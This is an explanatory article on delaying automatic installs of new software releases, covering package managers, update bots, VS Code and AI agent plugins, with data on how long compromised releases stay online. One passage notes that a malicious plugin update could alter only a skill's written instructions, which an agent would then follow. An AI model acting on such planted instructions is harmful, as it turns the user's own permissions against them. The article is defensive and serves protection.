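# Minimum release-age rules for AI agents and plugins that update automatically

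## Automatic updates, compromised releases and the idea of waiting

A minimum release-age rule makes a program wait a set time, such as three days, before installing a newly released version of some software. Many developers call this a cooldown. Its main purpose today is to protect against attackers, who sometimes publish a harmful version of software that thousands of people already trust. Somebody usually notices within hours or days, so a machine that waits can avoid installing the bad version. Package managers, the programs developers use to install shared code, widely adopted such rules in 2025 and 2026. AI agents now fetch and update add-ons in a similar way, which raises the question of whether a delay of a few days would protect their users too.

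### How new versions reach a machine

A release is a numbered version of a program or library, such as 4.1.0, that its developers have published. Most shared code is distributed through registries, which store releases and provide them on request. The largest is npm, the registry for JavaScript. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites a count of more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases on npm in September 2024. A package that other software needs to work is a dependency of that software. Dependencies have their own dependencies, and an npm project commonly has orders of magnitude more of these indirect dependencies than ones its developer chose.

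Few developers pick every version by hand. A project's configuration file usually gives a range for each dependency. For example, `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. When the package manager works out afresh which packages to install, it takes the newest release in the range, which developers call floating. If version 1.2.1 of a library fixes a security hole, every project that floats gets the fix automatically at its next fresh install.

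An automatic update is any version change that happens without a person choosing that version. Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot and Mend's Renovate check registries on a schedule and propose a change to the project when a newer release exists. Some projects merge these proposals without human review. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily and third-party automation merged about 8% of the bot's proposals.

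An AI agent adds more of these channels. Take a developer who is building a web shop in JavaScript on a laptop. The project names a few dozen dependencies and npm installs several hundred. Next to it runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. The developer has added a plugin for working with the shop's database. A plugin, as Anthropic defines it, is a directory of components that Claude Code installs and loads as one unit, and this one holds three kinds:

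- a skill, which is a file of written instructions, here on how to review a change to the database
- a hook, which is a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as after every edit
- an MCP server, a program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools; here the tool runs database queries

The plugin came from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch them. Anything the plugin runs has the developer's permissions, so it can open any file and use any stored password that the developer can. Its MCP server may be an npm package with many dependencies. The skill poses a different risk because an agent follows the skill's instructions, so a harmful new version of the plugin could change only one paragraph and contain no malicious code.

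Claude Code can also refresh its marketplaces and update installed plugins whenever it starts. According to Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces*, this is on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off by default for third-party ones. On an ordinary morning, the laptop may therefore receive new versions of the project's packages, the agent program and its plugins, and the developer has probably read none of them.

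### How a trusted project comes to publish something harmful

A compromised release is a version of trusted software that an attacker has published or altered to do harm. The attacker does not have to persuade anyone to install something unfamiliar, because people already have the software and automatic updates install the harmful version.

Attackers often release compromised versions using a stolen publishing credential, the password or token that a registry accepts as proof that a release comes from the project. In September 2025 an attacker phished the credentials of one npm maintainer and published altered versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser application that loaded it.

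Some harmful releases come from people authorized to publish them. The person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, in 2024 had spent a long time gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. In the "protestware" cases, developers shipped destructive updates to their own packages to protest against world events.

A project can also lose control of its build system, the automated process that turns source code into a finished release. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, analysed a case from May 2026 in which attackers ran their own code inside a JavaScript project's legitimate release process. That code published harmful packages with valid signatures under the project's real name.

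Compromised releases spread fast because the big language registries distribute packages as soon as they are published. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Package managers need to cool down* that on npm, PyPI (the Python registry) and RubyGems, a publish command makes a package installable worldwide in seconds. The Linux distribution Debian separates the two steps. An upload first lands in a branch called unstable and normally moves to the testing branch after 2 to 10 days, depending on its urgency and on whether the package has tests. A release-age rule gives npm users a similar delay, but without Debian's maintainers.

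### The rule, and one bad release hour by hour

A client, meaning any program that installs from the registry, may install a version at time *t* only if *t* − *p* ≥ *A*, where *p* is the time the registry published that version and *A* is the minimum release age. The registry should supply *p*, because an attacker who could set the date would backdate the release. *Minimum Release Age*, a documentation page for the update bot Renovate, requires the registry's timestamp for this reason. Each version has its own waiting period, so a newer release does not restart the wait for an older one.

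Suppose a library is at version 4.1.0 and an attacker with a stolen credential publishes 4.1.1. The registry takes two hours to withdraw it, about as long as npm took in September 2025. One machine that uses the library updates immediately, and another installs only releases that are at least three days old. The version numbers and the other times are invented.

| Time after the bad release | What happens | Machine that updates at once | Machine that waits three days |
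|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | Attacker publishes 4.1.1 | Runs 4.1.0 | Runs 4.1.0 |
| 20 min | Both machines check for updates | Installs 4.1.1; the harmful code runs | 4.1.1 is too new; stays on 4.1.0 |
| 2 h | Registry withdraws 4.1.1 | Still has 4.1.1 on disk | Stays on 4.1.0 |
| 5 h | Maintainers publish a clean 4.1.2 | Installs 4.1.2, after any theft has happened | 4.1.2 is too new; stays on 4.1.0 |
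| 72 h | 4.1.1 would have reached the required age | No change | 4.1.1 no longer exists on the registry |
| 77 h | 4.1.2 reaches the required age | No change | Installs 4.1.2 |

If a version is published at time *p* and the registry withdraws it at time *w*, a client that waits until releases reach a minimum age *A* avoids it whenever the exposure window, *w* − *p*, is shorter than *A*. For example, a 72-hour wait easily covers a two-hour exposure window.

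If a machine installs updates immediately but checks for them once a day at a random hour, it has about a one in twelve chance of checking during the two hours that a compromised release is available. But the packages in the September 2025 attack averaged around 24 million downloads every two hours. Many of those downloads would have been older versions that projects had pinned, so the number of victims was surely far smaller, though even a small fraction would be a lot of machines.

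In the table, the waiting machine also gets the clean 4.1.2 three days late. The delay is harmless if 4.1.2 only replaces the bad version, but it can be harmful if 4.1.2 fixes a vulnerability that someone is exploiting. Waiting also relies on somebody discovering that 4.1.1 is bad, so Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that the waiting machine benefits from other people's misfortune.

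GitHub, which has made three days the default wait for Dependabot's routine updates, warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. This is clearest for dormant code: if a payload does nothing visible for a month, a machine that waits three days will still install it. In the other two cases, whether waiting helps depends on how soon the harm shows, not on how the attacker got in. A destructive update from an angry maintainer that breaks thousands of projects on its first afternoon is likely to be removed long before three days have passed, while a careful attacker with a stolen password might stay hidden for weeks.

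### Pinning, scanning and signing

Three other defences often appear next to waiting, and it is easy to run them together.

Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version or to a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the content. It stops new releases from being installed automatically, but it doesn't help if the developer moves the pin to a newer version that is bad. On npm, a version number is enough to identify the content because a published version cannot change. Elsewhere, a label such as "v7" may later point to different code, so a hash is needed. This difference affected OpenAI after attackers published malicious versions of the JavaScript package axios in March 2026. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* gives the root cause as a misconfigured build workflow, which referred to one component by a movable label instead of a hash and had no minimum release age for new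 packages. Either measure would have made the attack harder.

Pinning also covers less than it appears to, because developers can pin the dependencies they chose, but those packages may still let their own float. He and colleagues simulated twelve months of updates for a large sample of npm packages and GitHub repositories. As expected, pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable code. Unexpectedly, it also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more direct and indirect dependencies, about 26% of the repositories studied, which they attribute to how npm resolves versions. A lock file, which records the exact version of every package in a project, solves most of this problem for a finished application until someone regenerates the file. The package manager then picks the newest version in each range again, unless a release-age rule prevents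 it.

Scanning means checking a release, automatically or by hand, for signs that it is malicious. It stops only what the scanner recognises. Scanning and waiting depend on each other more than the other measures do, because a scanner takes time to reach a new release and a client that installs in the first minute does so before the scan. Tanaka and colleagues describe the delay as the period in which detection tools and user reports can work. The wait does not assess the code, so a client with a three-day rule would install malware on the fourth day if nobody had reported it.

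Signing attaches a cryptographic proof of where a release came from. It stops an impostor who cannot produce the project's signature, but not harmful code that passes through the project's real release process. npm's version, called provenance, links a package to its source code and build instructions so that others can inspect them. However, npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that this does not guarantee the package is free of malicious code. SLSA wrote that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one" after the May 2026 attack confirmed this warning.

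### Where the idea came from

The waiting options in update bots were first meant to prevent broken builds. At the time, authors could withdraw an npm package during its first 24 hours, and a project that had already adopted the withdrawn version would then fail to build. In August 2017, Renovate's creator added a check named "unpublish-safe" that marked an update as pending until it was at least a day old (Arkins, 2017). In August 2019, Renovate gained a general setting called `stabilityDays`, described as the "Number of days required before a new release is considered to be stabilized" (Arkins, 2019). The default was zero. A team could use it to delay the update proposal or only the automatic merge. Renovate later renamed the setting `minimumReleaseAge`.

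Attackers were not a concern. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the 2019 option to the same worry about withdrawn packages, and by then npm had extended the period for withdrawing a package to 72 hours. Depfu, a competing update service, had introduced a similar delay of a few days to a month in June 2019 and promoted it as a way to send developers fewer proposals.

Security became the main reason for waiting in 2025. Dependabot added a cooldown setting in July, and several JavaScript package managers followed in the autumn. At the start of November, Renovate turned on a three-day wait for npm packages in its "best practices" configuration, a ready-made set of settings that projects can adopt. *Building a more secure npm ecosystem with Mend Renovate* (jvt.me, 2025) announced the change and explained that Renovate would not create an update branch until three days after publication unless a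 person explicitly asked for one.

Later that month the security engineer William Woodruff published the argument that most later discussion starts from, which Brockmeier (2026) summarises in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. Woodruff took ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, among them XZ Utils and the chalk and debug releases, and split each into preparation, a window of opportunity, detection, removal of the bad package, and clean-up. Preparation can take a long time, but the window, which opens when the harmful version is released, was under seven days in eight of the ten cases. A seven-day wait before updating would therefore have covered those eight.

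Woodruff estimated that a waiting period, which is free to turn on, would probably reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent. Woodruff also conceded that some attackers would evade detection and that the problem with shared code is fundamentally one of social trust. The estimate deserves some caution because it rests on ten famous attacks, a sample that excludes any attack that went undiscovered. Those ten were also discovered in years when most people installed new releases as soon as they appeared.

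## How package managers and editors enforce a release age

Woodruff's estimate holds only for installs where the release-age rule is enforced. Enforcement depends on small design decisions in each package manager, update bot and editor, and popular tools have made opposite choices on some of them.

### Choosing a version

A package manager applies the rule while it works out which version of each dependency to install:

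1. It lists the versions that satisfy the project's constraint, such as `^2.3.0`.
2. It reads each version's publication time from the registry.
3. It subtracts the delay from the current time to get a cutoff, and discards every version newer than that.
4. It chooses the newest version that remains.
5. If none remains, it either stops with an error or falls back to a version that is too new.

Suppose a developer runs an install at noon on 20 November 2026 with a seven-day delay, so the cutoff is noon on 13 November. The project accepts `^2.3.0` of a library with four versions, all invented for this example.

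| Version | Publication (noon) | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 | 10 September | 71 days | Old enough, but 2.4.0 is newer |
| 2.4.0 | 2 November | 18 days | The package manager installs this one |
| 2.4.1 | 16 November | 4 days | Too new |
| 3.0.0 | 5 November | 15 days | Old enough, but outside the range |

Without the rule the developer would get 2.4.1, which now has to wait until 23 November.

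If the project asked for `^2.4.1` instead, no version would remain after the third step. When its delay is switched on, npm then stops with an error. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* reproduces the message, which gives the cutoff date but also suggests that the requested version probably doesn't exist. A developer who doesn't know about the rule could spend a while looking for a typo.

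pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, behaves differently depending on who set the delay. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, a delay that the user configures is strict, so the install fails if no version is old enough. The built-in delay of one day isn't strict. If every version in the range is too new, pnpm installs one anyway, for the sake of backward compatibility.

This weakens the default against a common trick, publishing a new package whose name resembles a popular one. AWS's *Gating packages on version age* lists this among the attacks that a delay stops, since every version of the fake package is new, but pnpm's default doesn't enforce the delay in that case. Setting `minimumReleaseAge: 1440` in the configuration keeps the same one-day delay (pnpm counts in minutes) and enforces it strictly.

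The cutoff can also be a fixed date. npm has a rolling setting, `min-release-age`, which takes a number of days, and a fixed one, `before`, which takes a date. The fixed setting suits a team that wants the same install to give the same result six months later, but it blocks every release published after the date, useful or compromised, until somebody changes it. Only the rolling setting works as a cooldown, because its cutoff advances automatically. If one configuration file contains both, npm uses the fixed date.

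pnpm has a third option for long build jobs, a reference time from which the delay counts back, so that every step of the job uses the same cutoff. A reference time in the future would shorten the wait, and pnpm stops with an error if the project's file contains one more than ten minutes ahead.

### Which date counts

All of this depends on the second step returning a true publication time. npm and PyPI record one when a publisher uploads a release, but some registries don't provide dates. According to pnpm, these include some private registries and mirrors. By default, pnpm skips the check for a package without dates. Renovate used to do the same, but since version 42 it has treated an undated release as too new.

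Renovate holds an update when it can't find a release time, which is safer but more annoying than letting the update through. Three widely used stores of container images (packaged software environments), GitHub's, Quay and Amazon's ECR, don't provide release times, so Renovate holds updates to pinned images from them indefinitely unless the user relaxes the setting.

AWS recommends that a check treat an undated Python release as unverifiable, and lets each company decide whether to block it. AWS's sample script for npm packages blocks a version only if it finds a date and that date is too recent, so undated versions pass. The script then counts them in a message saying that all packages are older than 72 hours.

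A release-age rule can also go wrong when a company fetches packages through its own store, because the store may report a different date. Amazon's store, CodeArtifact, keeps the original publication time, but it also has a field called `publishedTime`, which it fills in when it first takes in a package. If the store did not capture the original publication time, this field shows when the store last updated its record, and the response doesn't indicate which of the two dates it contains. AWS warns against using the field for a release-age rule. A rule that relied on it could hold back a five-year-old library because the store updated its record that morning.

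The more dangerous errors make a new release look old. Docker images, for example, can carry a creation date that the publisher writes, so Renovate doesn't rely on that date.

Software that comes straight from a git repository has a similar weakness. The main example is GitHub Actions, where projects share ready-made steps for automated builds. A version of such a step is usually a git tag, a label that points to one commit (a saved state of the code). Dependabot calculates the version's age from the commit date, which can be much earlier than the date of the tag or release. If a maintainer releases a 100-day-old commit, Dependabot treats the release as 100 days old, so it passes a seven-day rule immediately.

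An attacker wouldn't even need to plan 100 days ahead, because git lets whoever makes a commit write any date on it.

An existing tag can also be changed to point to different code. Suppose a project pins an action to the hash behind the tag `v7.0.1`, and an attacker with access to the action's repository points that tag at harmful code. Renovate detects the changed hash and proposes the new one. When Renovate uses GitHub's list of tags, it measures the age from the original release of `v7.0.1`, so the update may pass the age check immediately. Docker Hub avoids this because it records the time of the last push to a tag, so a new push restarts the wait.

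### Indirect dependencies and lock files

A package manager can apply the release-age rule to every package because it selects every version. An update bot selects new versions only for dependencies that the developer listed. It then runs the package manager to rewrite the lock file, and the package manager may bring in new versions of indirect dependencies.

Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes a conflict between pnpm's and Dependabot's release-age rules. Dependabot proposed an update to one package, and its rewrite of the lock file also picked up a new version of caniuse-lite, a table of browser features that gets a new release almost every day. That version was under four and a half hours old when pnpm checked the lock file in the project's automated tests, so pnpm rejected it. Dependabot's own delay would never have covered this package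 because it applies only to direct dependencies, though the developer experienced the rejection as a bug. Classmethod advised exempting caniuse-lite and warned that once one package in a Dependabot group has finished its wait, the others can go into the same proposal early.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Akaike (2026) found in *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* that when only npm's configuration had a delay, Dependabot kept proposing versions that npm couldn't install.

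Renovate recommends setting the delay in both places. It also passes its own cutoff to npm when npm rewrites a lock file, which covers the indirect dependencies. But if the existing lock file contains a package newer than the cutoff, npm fails, and Renovate retries without any cutoff and logs a warning. Full enforcement begins only after someone regenerates the lock file from scratch.

At install time, pnpm rechecks the release age of every version already in the lock file, because an outside contributor might have produced the file on a machine with a weaker rule or none. Teams that trust everyone who can edit the file can turn this check off, which saves memory on large projects.

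AWS's sample procedure puts the check in the build pipeline instead. It generates a lock file without installing anything, compares each version's release date with the cutoff, and runs the install only if every version passes. The check comes first because installing a package can run its code.

### Exceptions and mistakes

Every tool provides a way to bypass the delay, usually an exclusion list, partly for security fixes and partly for a company's own packages. Both npm and pnpm accept patterns such as `@myorg/*`, which lets everything under that organisation's name install immediately. On npm, the exemption covers only the listed packages, so their dependencies are still delayed.

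Excluding a package by name exempts its future releases even after the reason for the exclusion has passed. A developer who excludes a library to get one urgent fix and forgets to remove the exclusion will also receive any compromised release of that library within minutes of publication. pnpm lets developers exclude a single version, such as `nx@21.6.5`, and has an optional setting that deletes exclusions once the lock file no longer uses them.

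Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, lets developers approve versions one at a time, without keeping a list. Rust's design proposal, *cargo_min_publish_age* (2026), uses a 14-day delay as its example and allows an override for urgent cases. The developer runs a command such as `cargo update foo --precise 1.5.10`, and the lock file records the choice. Version 1.5.11 still has to wait like any other release. This seems the better design, because forgetting about an approval does no harm. As of August 2026, Cargo's version of the rule worked only in the experimental "nightly" builds.

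Other failures come from mistakes in configuration files. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository whose Dependabot file contained `default: 4` where the correct key was `default-days: 4`. Dependabot ignored the line, so the project had no delay. pnpm also silently ignored a misspelled `minimumReleaseAge` until the run-up to version 12, which reports the unknown setting.

Developers can also confuse the units, because npm measures the release age in days and pnpm measures it in minutes. Copying 7 from an npm file into a pnpm file sets a wait of seven minutes. Copying 1440 from a pnpm file into an npm file would restrict npm to versions at least 1440 days (almost four years) old.

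### The defaults in late 2026

| Tool | Default wait | What waits | What skips the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days | Proposals for routine updates | Security updates |
| pnpm | 1 day | Direct and indirect dependencies | Packages without dates; ranges in which every version is too new |
| npm | None | Direct and indirect dependencies, once a user sets a delay | Packages on the exclusion list |
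| VS Code | 2 hours | Automatic updates of extensions | Manual updates, fresh installs, trusted publishers |

Dependabot's three-day default is the newest of these. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced it in July for every kind of package that the bot supports on github.com, and projects can choose another length or opt out. GitHub described three days as a compromise between outlasting most attacks and not delaying updates longer than necessary.

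pnpm made its delay the default in version 11, which stephane-robert.info dates to 28 April 2026 from the registry's own records. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, listed it among several defaults that had moved to safer values. The one-day length rests on pnpm's view that the registry usually removes a malicious release within an hour.

npm added its setting in February 2026 and has left it off, including in version 12, which came out in July. It is the standard tool for the largest registry, so a JavaScript developer who has changed nothing still gets new releases the moment they appear. Even a one-day default there would probably protect more people than any of the longer waits that careful teams choose for themselves.

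VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has by far the shortest wait. Its extensions are add-ons that run on the developer's machine, and many people let them update automatically. InfoQ (2026) reports that version 1.123, released on 3 June, waits two hours before automatically installing a new extension release. The editor shows why an update is pending and when it will happen, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the user can press the Update button to install it immediately. Someone installing an extension for the first time also gets the newest version, however recent it is.

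VS Code's two-hour delay is short. The altered chalk and debug packages of September 2025 stayed on npm for about that long, so a similar attack on an extension could reach the first waiting editors just as the marketplace was removing it. Microsoft soon made the length adjustable through a new setting, `extensions.autoUpdateDelay`, which Neowin covered about two weeks after the delay itself. Editors built on VS Code don't necessarily inherit the delay or the setting. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a user of one such editor, Cursor, asked its developers to add the setting.

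Extensions from publishers that Microsoft trusts, including GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft itself, skip the two-hour delay. InfoQ called this a strange exemption for publishers with massive numbers of installs. The exemption has some justification, since large companies may well guard their accounts better than a lone volunteer does. But the delay is meant to protect users when an attacker controls a trusted account, and the publisher's reputation is no protection then. A bad release from one of these publishers would also reach the most machines. Anyone who knows about an important fix can already use the Update button to get it without waiting.

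### What projects chose for themselves

Before GitHub set a default, Dependabot users who wanted to delay updates had to add a cooldown themselves. Tanaka and colleagues selected the 1,462 of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration, then read every change to those configurations between July 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 135 repositories, about 9 percent, adopted a cooldown during that period. Adoption sped up in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, but the study could not separate the attack's effect from general growth.

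None of the 135 projects gave up the feature entirely. The few removals were due to technical problems, such as Dependabot failing because it didn't yet support a delay for some kind of package. Adopters tended to have more contributors, more Dependabot proposals and a published security policy, so they probably already paid attention to updates and security.

A repository can set a separate delay for each kind of package it uses, and 251 such settings were in place at the end of the study. Of these, 244 included a general delay, which was seven days in 157 cases (64.3 percent) and between 2 and 42 days in the rest. Under 10 percent of projects gave major, minor and patch releases separate delays, and only five settings excluded particular packages. As the tools' designers expected, the exclusions were for the organisation's own packages, security-critical libraries such as cryptography,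 and one component that was blocking a project's tests.

Two of the researchers independently read the commit messages and discussions behind each of the 135 adoptions. They found no clear reason in 43 cases. Security was the only motive in another 75, and 43 of those were responses to a linter, a program that scans files for known weaknesses. One such linter, zizmor, by default flags any Dependabot delay shorter than seven days, which may help explain the choice of seven days. Datadog publishes a similar rule with the same minimum, but justifies it by the number of proposals that maintainers would otherwise have to handle.

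The popularity of a seven-day delay is therefore weak evidence of how long compromised releases survive. Many projects may have chosen it only to clear a linter warning. Tanaka and colleagues caution that the figure is not evidence of an optimal delay. Linters do seem effective at spreading the rule, though. All six projects that lengthened their general delay during the study moved from three or four days to seven, and no project shortened its general delay.

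Git dates matter because the projects in the study most often used the delay for GitHub Actions, where Dependabot measures a release's age least reliably. GitHub Actions accounted for 116 of the 251 settings, more than any other kind of package.

### Installs outside the project

A delay in a project's configuration file protects only installs that run inside that project. Suppose the developer of the web shop tries out a tool from another folder using `npx`, a command that comes with npm and downloads and runs a package in one step. npm doesn't read the web shop's file there, so if no delay is set elsewhere, the newest version runs even if an attacker published it a minute earlier.

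Moving the setting into the user's own npm configuration covers that laptop, but only for npm, because each package manager has its own settings. A project can also loosen the developer's own stricter rule, because npm gives priority to command-line options, then environment variables, then the project's configuration file, then the user's.

A company can avoid these problems by enforcing the delay between its machines and the public registries. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy, a server through which the company's laptops and build machines fetch their packages. It holds back npm and PyPI releases for seven days. The company uses a proxy because a setting in one project doesn't apply to a forgotten build file or a colleague's laptop.

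The proxy carries out the third step of the selection before the package manager receives the list of versions. It removes versions that are too new, so the package manager picks an older one and needs no release-age feature of its own. If a lock file names a removed version, the download fails with a "not found" error. For Dart packages, which have a three-day wait, Jurković chose to let a version already in the lock file download even if it is too new.

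In its first twelve days, the proxy blocked 71 downloads. Those Jurković checked were normal releases of popular tools such as vite and rollup, as well as caniuse-lite, the package that had caused problems for Dependabot and pnpm. The blocked downloads show that requests for very new versions are routine, but they aren't evidence that the proxy has stopped an attack yet.

Unlike a client's setting, the proxy also lets an administrator block one exact version for the whole company, including copies that the proxy has already stored, and it logs the account or build machine behind every download. After an attack, the company can use the log to look up who installed the bad release.

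A proxy still doesn't delay every download. At Jurković's company, Maven and Go packages pass through without any wait, and Docker images bypass the proxy. A laptop that can reach the public registry directly can also avoid the proxy, unless the company blocks that route. A package proxy also doesn't delay extensions that an editor downloads from its own marketplace.

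## How long compromised releases stay available

A minimum release age helps only if a compromised release is withdrawn before it reaches that age, so the rule's usefulness depends on how long compromised releases usually stay available.

### The share that outlasts a delay

Let *T* be the exposure window of a compromised release and *d* the delay a client applies. The survival function *S*(*d*) is the share of compromised releases still available after *d*, those with *T* > *d*. It starts at 100 percent for a client that doesn't wait and never rises as the delay grows.

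Suppose attackers compromise five libraries and the bad releases stay available for 1 hour, 3 hours, 20 hours, 4 days and 30 days. Two of the five are still available after one day, so *S*(1 day) is 40 percent. A client with a one-day delay avoids the other three, so the share it avoids, 1 − *S*(*d*), is 60 percent.

A delay of *d* days avoids at least 1 − *S*(*d*) of compromised releases, and in practice it may avoid more, because a release that outlasts the delay reaches only the clients that check for updates before it is removed. For example, a machine that waits one day but updates once a month has about a one in ten chance of installing a release that stays available for four days, since it can install that release only during the last three.

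All of this assumes that somebody withdraws the release and that the client can't get it afterwards, but the second assumption can fail. Modules for the Go programming language usually live in GitHub repositories, but developers normally download them through a public proxy, which keeps copies so that old builds still work. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied a 2025 campaign in which attackers republished real Go modules under their own account names, with a hidden downloader added. They searched about 12 million entries in the proxy's index and found 2,289 malicious versions. Of those that had disappeared from GitHub, at least 99.4 percent were still available through the proxy. The Go team cleaned up 1,377 versions after the researchers reported them.

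The modules were imitations, not new releases of the originals, but the proxy would keep a copy of either. For a Go developer, *T* ends when the proxy stops supplying the version, however quickly GitHub deletes the repository. Mirrors, servers that copy a registry's contents, cause the same problem for Python. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major mirrors of PyPI. No delay protects people who install from a mirror that never deletes anything.

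### The famous attacks

The chalk and debug attack is the usual example of compromised releases that were available only briefly. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk*, the attackers posed as npm support and claimed that the maintainer's two-factor login needed updating. They altered 18 packages.

The usual figure of two hours is approximate. In Harel's (2025) timeline, the first harmful version appeared at 13:16 UTC on 8 September 2025, and people raised the alarm on GitHub at about 15:20. A two-hour delay like VS Code's would have ended at 15:16, a few minutes before anyone warned about the package.

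Estimates for other attacks also vary because writers measure to different end points. For the August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* measures until security researchers reach a verdict on the package, and gives four hours. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the package was published at 22:32 UTC, npm was alerted at 02:44, and the package was removed within the next hour, so it was available for about four to five hours.

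The gap between detection and response was proportionally larger for the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026. Researchers detected it after 20 to 26 minutes, but the maintainers needed up to an hour and 43 minutes to deprecate every version, according to the developer who blogs as xergioalex. Deprecating an npm version adds a warning but doesn't prevent installation. These differences wouldn't affect a client that waits a day before installing a release, but they could determine whether one that waits two hours installs a compromised version.

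Woodruff's ten attacks, which insanitybit (2025) goes through by name in *on dependency cooldowns*, include several of these. Ultralytics appears twice because attackers returned with a stolen PyPI token after the first compromise, according to *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*. The table combines Woodruff's findings with durations from other accounts of the same attacks.

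| Attack | What the software does | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Compresses files | About 5 weeks |
| Ultralytics, first attack | Recognises objects in images | Under 2 weeks |
| Ultralytics, second attack | Recognises objects in images | Under 1 day |
| tj-actions | Lists changed files during automated builds | About 1 day |
| chalk and debug | Colour and log text in JavaScript programs | About 2 hours |
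| Nx | Builds JavaScript projects | 4 to 5 hours |
| Rspack | Bundles JavaScript code | Under 2 weeks |
| num2words | Writes numbers out as words | Under 2 weeks |
| Kong Ingress Controller | Routes network traffic | Under 2 weeks |
| web3.js | Connects programs to the Solana blockchain | A few hours |

The two-week limit is used because Woodruff found that a 14-day delay would have covered every attack except XZ Utils. Eight of the ten attacks ended within a week, so three of the four with that limit must have done so.

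A minimum release age does not always help, even when harmful code is available only briefly. In the tj-actions case, the attacker pointed existing version labels at harmful code. Projects that referred to the action by label ran that code at their next build, without an update that a delay could have held back. The attack should not count as one that waiting would have prevented unless the project had pinned a hash.

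Leif Dreizler, a security engineer at Semgrep, compiled a newer list of ten attacks in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026). He kept XZ Utils, tj-actions, Nx and chalk and added LiteLLM (40 minutes), TanStack (30 minutes), axios (3 hours), the self-spreading npm worm Shai-Hulud (1 day), its successor of November 2025 (3 days) and polyfill.io (4 months). Again, eight of the ten ended within a week. One of the two exceptions, polyfill.io, is of little use for judging release-age rules because websites loaded the script directly from a web address, so its users had no version to wait for.

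GitHub's evidence for the three-day default covers more attacks in less detail. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and names four in which registries or maintainers pulled the bad versions within hours: axios, web3.js, ua-parser-js (which identifies browsers) and Ledger Connect Kit (which links cryptocurrency wallets to websites). GitHub concludes that a delay could have filtered out the majority of the 21, but it doesn't give the exact number or say how long the bad versions stayed available in the other 17 incidents. The review therefore supports waiting in general, but doesn't show that three days is better than one or seven.

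### Larger counts

The most useful measurements come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which is mainly about a different defence, pnpm's optional check on how a release was published. To test that check, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of an existing package. The attacks date from 2018 (eslint-scope) to March 2026 (axios) and include 41 malicious releases.

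Half of those 41 releases were removed within about 3.1 hours, and the longest known time one stayed available was two and a half days. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day delay would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day delay. The remaining release has no known removal time.

The median fits the common view that attackers often have only a few hours, which Willison also expresses in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Risky Bulletin's *rubygems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised developers to wait at least three hours before updating. A three-hour delay would have outlasted at most half of these releases.

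Santos-Grueiro also took a census of npm malware advisories, the public warnings in GitHub's database, from April 2023 to 27 September 2026. It counted only packages with at least three advisory-free versions published at least 30 days before the first malicious one, which excludes the many fake packages that are malicious from the start. The census found 1,654 attacked packages with 4,229 malicious versions, far more than any list of well-known cases includes.

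The census uses advisory dates because it doesn't have removal times for so many versions. Of these versions, 76 percent had an advisory within one day of publication, 83 percent within seven days, 90 percent within 30 days and more than 99 percent within a year. Advisories often appear after npm has removed the version, so the versions were probably available for less time than these figures imply.

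Subtracting each share from 100 percent gives estimates of *S*(*d*):

| Delay *d* | Dreizler's ten attacks | Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases | Santos-Grueiro's 4,229 npm versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 70–80% | At least half | Not measured |
| 1 day | 30–50% | 12% | 24% |
| 3 days | 20–30% | 2% | 17–24% |
| 7 days | 20% | 2% | 17% |

Dreizler's column contains ranges because some attack windows, once rounded, are exactly as long as the delay, so a "one-day" attack may or may not outlast a one-day wait. Woodruff's ten attacks give the same 20 percent at seven days. The census has figures only for one day and seven days, so the three-day figure lies somewhere between them.

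The columns differ considerably, but in each, most compromised releases are still available after two hours and most are gone after a day. After that, removals slow. In the census, a client that waited a week instead of a day would have avoided roughly 300 more of the 4,229 versions, and one that waited a month would have avoided about 300 more than that. For widely used packages, a reasonable central guess is that one compromised release in five is still available after a day and one in ten after a week.

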